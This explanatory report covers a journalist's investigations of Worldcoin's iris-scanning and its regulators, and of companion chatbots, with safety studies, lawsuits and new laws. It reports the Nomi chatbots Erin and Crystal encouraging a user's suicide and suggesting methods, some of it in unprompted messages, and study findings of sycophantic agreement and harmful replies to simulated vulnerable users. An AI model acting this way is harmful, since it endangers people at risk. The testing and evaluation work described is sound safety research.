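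There is a good case for what Worldcoin was trying to build. Online votes, handouts and discussions work less well when one person can pose as thousands, and AI makes false accounts cheaper and more convincing. Requiring real names would solve some of this but seriously harm dissidents and anyone else who needs to be anonymous. A service that proves an account belongs to one human, without revealing which one, would avoid that harm.

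Bryan Ford, who wrote one of the first papers on this problem in 2008, told BuzzFeed News that a private solution would be a significant advance, though he considered Worldcoin's central database a massive invasion of privacy. Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, viewed the project more favorably. According to Roberts (2023), he considered it a worthy attempt at a very hard problem, with real risks that rival projects also face in different forms.

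One limit of Worldcoin's verification is that people can sell their verified accounts. In 2024, Straits Times reporters visited a Singapore mall on six days and found that most of those queuing for eye scans were migrant workers following an agent's instructions (*Queues spotted in S'pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*). One worker said that they each received about 45 Singapore dollars in cash on average for handing over their accounts. A website that checks such an account could confirm that a unique human once stood in front of an Orb, but couldn't tell who is using the account now.

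### Regulators since 2023

Worldcoin launched its currency on July 24, 2023, after about 2 million people had signed up in the test phase, according to The Conversation. That week, Kenya's data commissioner warned the public to ask how the project would use their data. TechCabal's *Kenyans are scanning their irises in exchange for Worldcoin tokens* (2023) reports that policy analysts found the statement too weak, since recruiters had worked in Nairobi's malls for much of 2022. The government suspended the project days later, and in September students who had been scanned testified to a parliamentary inquiry (Ogina and Tongola, 2023). In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete Kenyans' biometric data, in part because it had obtained their consent by offering cryptocurrency.

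In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting and processing personal data in Spain. Forkast's *Spain hits pause on Worldcoin’s data collection over privacy concerns* lists the reasons as scans of minors, poor information and no way to withdraw consent. When the order expired, the company made a legally binding promise not to resume until Bavaria's regulator reached a final decision, according to the AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024). Bavaria's regulator led the case because the company's main European establishment was there.

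The Bavarian authority, BayLDA, had opened its inquiry in April 2023 because of a request for information from the French regulator, according to its decision (BayLDA, 2025). There is therefore no basis for crediting Guo and Renaldi's article, published a year earlier. BayLDA reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation, which took over responsibility for the data at the launch, for storing iris codes as plain text in a database until May 14, 2024. It also ordered the foundation to erase codes collected through its European subsidiary, obtain explicit consent and let people delete their data.

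The foundation had argued that the codes were not personal data, because they carried no names and outsiders had neither the Orb's cameras nor its algorithm. It also said that relying on users' consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the system. It already let users cancel their World ID, the credential it issues, and have their codes erased, but said that even this had a significant downside. The objection to consent is partly right, because people can withdraw consent, and the Orb can't recognize a returning person whose code has been erased. But if erasing the code also cancels the World ID, each person can still hold only one valid ID at a time. The main problem would be that someone could collect a reward twice or return to a website that had banned them.

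Worldcoin, now called World, appealed the German regulator's orders. According to Coinspeaker's *German Regulator Orders World App to Delete All Biometric Data, Firm Appeals*, World replied that the findings concerned outdated technology. The deadlines in the orders start only when the decision becomes final.

### What the redesign changes

On May 15, 2024, the project began splitting each iris code into pieces held by different parties, which can compare a new code with the old ones without reassembling any code. The foundation said it had erased the original codes. BayLDA could not yet verify this and ordered the erasure of the pieces too. At that stage, the parties holding the pieces included the foundation's own subsidiary and Tools for Humanity, so the protection relied partly on a promise between closely connected organizations, backed by a contractual penalty.

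In January 2026, the company told Spain's regulator that a later version of its system makes the data anonymous once it leaves the Orb and lets users keep their biometric data on their own phones. It had also published the Orb's hardware design. The regulator replied with a formal warning that the code generated from a scan might still be biometric data, and that users might not fully control data they could reach only through the company's app (AEPD, 2026). It also said the company's documents had not settled whether the scans were necessary and proportionate. The regulator issued the warning as a preventive measure and did not find a violation (PPC Land, 2026), but the warning led the company to postpone its return to Spain, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

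These changes improve on a database of face and body images by reducing what a thief or a curious employee could learn. But they don't help people in a queue understand what they are agreeing to, and encryption doesn't make it easier for someone who has lost their job to refuse $20. The company's plan for Spain came closer to addressing the second problem, since it would have replaced tokens with subscriptions and benefits from local or online services. Those are less tempting to someone who needs cash, though they are still a reward for a scan.

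Guo's 2021 report with Hikmat Noori on Afghanistan shows why the records still matter after people have spent their reward. The US-funded Afghan Personnel and Pay System began in 2016 to stop officials from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. Much like Worldcoin, it was meant to make sure that each payment went to one real person. By 2021 it had about half a million records, each with at least 40 data fields, including relatives' names and a number linked to a biometric profile, according to Red Sky Alliance's reprint. The system had no deletion policy, even for a Taliban takeover.

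It is unclear whether the Taliban ever used that system. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* cites a former government adviser who heard that ministry staff lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed the Americans had removed the servers. It also describes a former commander whom the Taliban detained and scanned with a captured American device. They told him they would kill him if the device confirmed he had been in the military, but it found no match. Worldcoin's codes are much less dangerous because they contain no names or family trees, but the email addresses, phone numbers and identity cards that operators collected could reduce that difference.

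World is still growing. Its foundation raised $52.5 million in July 2026 by selling tokens to investors and reported more than 18 million verified people, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). That is less than 2 percent of the billion people it had hoped to reach by 2023. The foundation now presents the system mainly as a way to tell people from AI. In 2023, a company official had already told Fortune that the project would probably not be the one to provide a basic income.

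The Bavarian decision would do little for the people in Guo and Renaldi's article, even if it is upheld on appeal. Its erasure orders cover only data from July 24, 2023 onward, and the Orbs had scanned these people by March 2022. Guo had asked whether the company deleted the biometrics from its test phase, and that was still unclear in 2023, according to The Conversation. World has since said that it deleted the biometric data it had collected earlier.

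## What did her reporting show about companion chatbots?

*An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025) is based on screenshots of a conversation that alarmed Al Nowatzki, who gave them to MIT Technology Review in early 2025. Most of the people in Guo's other investigations did not know what a company would do with the data it collected from them, but Nowatzki was deliberately testing the chatbot. A podcaster from Minnesota, aged 46 at the time, he performs dramatic readings of his conversations with language models. He often pushes the models into absurd situations to see what they will produce, partly to "mark off the dangerous spots".

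### Erin and Crystal

The conversation took place on Nomi, a companion chatbot platform from Glimpse AI, a small, self-funded company. Users choose a type of relationship and the chatbot's personality traits and interests. Nowatzki set up a romantic companion called Erin, with his wife's knowledge, and talked to it for five months.

He led the chatbot, Erin, into a love triangle and then told it that the other woman had shot it dead. Erin replied that it couldn't keep talking because it was dead, so he told it to communicate from the afterlife. In late January he wrote that he wanted to be where Erin was, and the chatbot encouraged him. When he spelled out that this would mean killing himself, it still agreed and suggested methods. When he asked for more encouragement, it told him directly to do it.

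Nowatzki, who never intended to act on any of this, calls the chatbot a "yes-and" machine, after the improv rule that performers accept whatever a partner says and build on it. That describes well how the conversation went wrong, since each reply was a plausible next line in the story. But a safe system should have dropped the story once he said plainly that he was talking about a real person's death.

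In early February he tried again with a new chatbot, Crystal, on the default settings. He wanted to find out whether the ridiculous plot or Erin's personality settings had caused the problem. When he talked about despair and suicidal thoughts, Crystal recommended methods within six prompts.

He had also turned on a new feature that lets Nomi's chatbots send messages while the user is away. The next day he found two from Crystal, both encouraging him to kill himself, though he had written nothing in the meantime. A safeguard that only screens what a user types would have missed them.

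### The argument over censorship

Nowatzki posted his screenshots of Erin on Nomi's Discord channel. A volunteer moderator removed them as too sensitive and suggested that he write to customer support. He asked the company for a "hard stop" whenever a conversation turned to suicide, or at least a message in each reply pointing to 988, the US crisis line. A support specialist answered that the company cared about suicide awareness but didn't want to censor its AI's "language and thoughts". Nowatzki wrote back that chatbots have no thoughts to censor, but got no reply. The company later barred him from the Discord chat for a week without saying why.

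Glimpse AI's chief executive, Alex Cardinell, did not answer Guo's detailed questions about safeguards. An unnamed representative told her that blocking words and refusing every sensitive conversation would also have severe consequences, and that the company preferred to teach its AI to listen and care about the user. The representative said malicious users could still get around the chatbot's "prosocial instincts", and that the company welcomed reports that helped strengthen them.

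The worry about refusals is reasonable, because someone who finally mentions suicidal thoughts and gets a canned refusal may not mention them again. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* makes the related point that suicide is a complex social problem and that chatbot companies face the same hard tradeoffs as social media companies. But the company's argument only counts against cutting off the conversation. A chatbot can show a crisis line and keep talking, and a company can forbid it to encourage suicide without forbidding the subject. The suggestion that malicious users were to blame also doesn't fit Crystal well, since Nowatzki had left it on its default settings.

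Meetali Jain, a lawyer who runs the nonprofit Tech Justice Law, told Guo that what Nomi called censorship was just guardrails, the ordinary rules that filter a model's output. Jain had a stake in the issue because she was already suing Character.AI, a much larger companion platform, over the death of a 14-year-old boy. Jonathan May, who builds empathetic chatbots at the University of Southern California, had no such stake. He called it irresponsible to ascribe a self to a model and pointed out that Nomi's website advertised "an AI companion with memory and a soul".

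### What two conversations can prove

Nowatzki's screenshots show that Nomi could encourage suicide and give methods to a user who had plainly said what he meant. Crystal's replies show that it could do so without five months of strange role-play or a special personality.

Nowatzki's two conversations are weak evidence of how often Nomi's chatbots failed when suicide came up. If the conversations had been a random sample, two failures out of two would be good evidence that the failure rate was above about 16 percent. But Nowatzki raised the subject on purpose and kept pressing, which most users never do. Guo found posts on Nomi's Discord, going back to 2023, from several other users whose chatbots had brought up suicide, but nobody knows how many conversations on the subject went well.

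The test also could not show that such replies cause harm, because nobody was at risk. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies chatbots and mental health at MIT, told Guo that an exchange like this could nudge someone with depression to act. His judgment is plausible, but the case includes no measurement of that effect.

Others soon ran similar tests. Ciriello (2025) described his own tests of Nomi in *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1041* lists five reports about the platform, but they appear to come from only two sources, Guo's article and Ciriello's. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a separate test in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy with 10 popular chatbots, and several urged him to kill himself. Raicu also used Guo's article as the basis of an ethics case study for teaching, in *Chatbots and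 Agency*.

### Controlled tests

To estimate a failure rate, researchers have to run many conversations under the same conditions. They can't ethically test chatbots on suicidal people, so they usually have one language model play the user and another grade the replies.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or a misogynistic "incel" identity. Each had 40 ordinary exchanges with Replika, a widely used companion app, to give the account a history. They then went through a series of risky scenarios, for a total of 1,674 pairs of messages. A grading model classified 15.2 percent of Replika's replies as harmful, compared with 35.7 percent when the researchers repeated the test on Character.AI.

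Most of the harm came from chatbots agreeing with users. About 91 percent of Replika's replies supported or mirrored what the user had written, which is dangerous when the user is describing a plan to stop eating rather than a hobby. This explanation is similar to Nowatzki's "yes-and" one but has much better evidence.

Yet none of Replika's replies were harmful in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, compared with 46.9 percent in the one about withdrawing from other people. The app apparently handled explicit mentions of suicide much better than the isolation that can precede them. But the published percentages suggest only about 32 replies in each depression scenario, and a sample that small could contain no harmful replies even if the true rate were as high as 9 percent.

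Replika looks worse in a larger test, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers work for Singapore's media regulator, IMDA. They invented six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, and simulated each at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it. They ran 10 conversations per person and stage on each of eight chatbot setups, or 960 in all. The setups were Replika, three Character.AI personas (Best Friend, Bully Cheerleader and Therapist) and four general-purpose chatbots.

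The grading model looked for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as glorifying suicide, discouraging human contact or taking the place of professional care. It found an average of 15.1 instances per 20-turn conversation in the companion apps and 5.0 in the general chatbots. The results for each setup are more informative:

| Setup | Conversations with at least five harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% |
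| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The Therapist persona did worse than the Bully persona. Grok, a general-purpose chatbot from xAI, did about as badly as the companion apps, so the label "companion" is not a reliable guide to risk. Replika's average rose from 6 instances to 18 when the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it.

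The two studies got different results for Replika partly because they measured different things. Juneja and Lomidze marked each reply as harmful or not, while Liao and colleagues could count several harmful behaviors in one reply. The app may also have changed between the tests. Both studies used OpenAI models as graders. Juneja and Lomidze's grader matched human judgments on 86.8 percent of 250 message pairs. In the Singapore study, six experts approved the definitions of harmful behavior, which is a weaker check because it does not show that the grader applied them correctly. The large gaps between products are probably real, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Neither study included Nomi, so its failure rate is still unknown.

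General-purpose chatbots readily meet Nowatzki's minimum request, a message about a crisis line. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 of these chatbots in September 2026. The scripted user mentioned suicidal thoughts, then turned down suggestions of outside help up to 10 times. All 17 recommended help at the start, nearly always in the first reply.

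After that, the chatbots differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all 10 refusals. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

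It isn't clear that more persistence is better. The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe but rarely mentioned outside help again, while Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referrals but hardly ever asked about safety once the user changed the subject. Only 2 percent of the replies urging outside help included a question about what was stopping the person from seeking it, though that question is central to suicide prevention training for laypeople. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that consumer apps may add.

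None of these experiments measures what happens to real users. According to an article reproduced in the MIT Media Lab's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging*, research by MIT and OpenAI on millions of ChatGPT messages found that heavier daily users tended to be lonelier, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

### What people tell a companion

Some people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a woman named Rottenberg used ChatGPT for recipes and cover letters. She also used a prompt popular on Reddit to have it act as a therapist called Harry. After her death, the chat log contained a record of distress she had kept from everyone else.

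Guo discussed the privacy risks of companion chatbots in November 2025, in a published exchange with Melissa Heikkilä of the Financial Times for *The State of AI*, a series the newspaper produced with MIT Technology Review. Guo argued that companion chatbots depend on intimate disclosure even more than other AI products do. The more people reveal, the better a companion can keep them engaged, and the longer they stay, the more they reveal. The company can use these conversations to train its models, and the personal details are valuable to advertisers. Guo therefore sees the privacy risk as part of how the product works. Unlike the people whose résumés ended up in scraped training sets, companion users type in the information themselves, but they do so in what feels like a private conversation.

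Heikkilä agreed and compared chatbots with social media, which she thought had the same problem in a milder form. She explained that chatbots are so agreeable because companies train them partly on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. She worried that a flattering, persuasive system with detailed information about its user would be an unusually manipulative advertising tool. She also noted that companies generally collect chat data unless users opt out.

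Guo and Heikkilä differ mostly in emphasis. Guo concentrated on companion apps and the gaps in the laws about them, while Heikkilä wrote about chatbots in general and how companies will make money from them. Both arguments are mainly about incentives. They give good reasons to expect misuse, but neither writer documents a company using someone's confession to sell them something.

In her contribution, Guo cited research by the security company Surfshark that found four of five companion apps collected data that could be used to track people for advertising. The exception was Nomi. A company can do relatively little to track its users and still sell a chatbot that encourages them to kill themselves, so a rule aimed at one problem may do nothing about the other.

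### The lawsuits

The parties in the Character.AI case that Jain discussed with Guo agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict on whether a chatbot caused the boy's death. Most current litigation concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant but many people use as a companion.

San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman is now handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of them, Jain represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that conversations with ChatGPT had convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The suit alleges that when Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, it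 neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

What the families have to prove depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. If it is a product, they can use strict liability and would have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would leave the families to prove negligence. The families reply that the defect lies in design choices that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

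Causation may be harder to prove. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he'd had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The earlier thoughts are relevant to whether the chatbot caused his death. The number of referrals is less persuasive, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and do harm in the next. For much the same reason, Liao and colleagues counted harmful behavior even when the same reply contained something protective.

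A judge also refused OpenAI's bid to dismiss or pause a federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling does not decide who was responsible.

Government lawsuits against OpenAI combine claims about self-harm and privacy. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued the company separately, in complaints that share long identical passages. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it called its products safe although they could encourage suicide, violence and delusions. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and some, including Montana, rely on a state privacy law. A proposed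 class action filed on October 13 on behalf of a mother and her two children is entirely about children's data.

### The companion-chatbot laws

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

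California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires suicide-prevention protocols, disclosure that the user is talking to AI, and regular reminders for minors (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025). It also lets injured users sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that would have restricted minors' access to companion chatbots. He argued that children can't prepare for a world full of AI if the state keeps them from using it.

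Both laws require the kind of referral that every chatbot in the study by Nepal and colleagues already gave, and the researchers note that current laws don't specify what should happen when someone refuses one. From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These reports will give the public a rough idea of how often users mention suicide to companion chatbots, but they won't include how often a chatbot encouraged suicide.

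Guo was right that these laws mostly don't address privacy. SB 243 bars companies from identifying users in their annual reports, but neither state's law limits the use of conversations for training or advertising. General privacy laws may still apply. *We need to talk about chatbot privacy*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds the same pattern in dozens of other state bills, which mention safety far more often than privacy. Deciding which data to protect is part of the difficulty, because a rule that covers only what users type and what the chatbot answers could miss other data the system produces.

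No public evidence connects Guo's Nomi article to either state's law, and her exchange with Heikkilä appeared after both had passed.

Federal proposals have focused on children's safety. The GUARD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban companion chatbots for minors, and the House has its own bill, the Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Bots Act. A ban for minors could reduce adults' privacy, because companies would have to check everyone's age, usually by collecting an identity document or a face scan. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.
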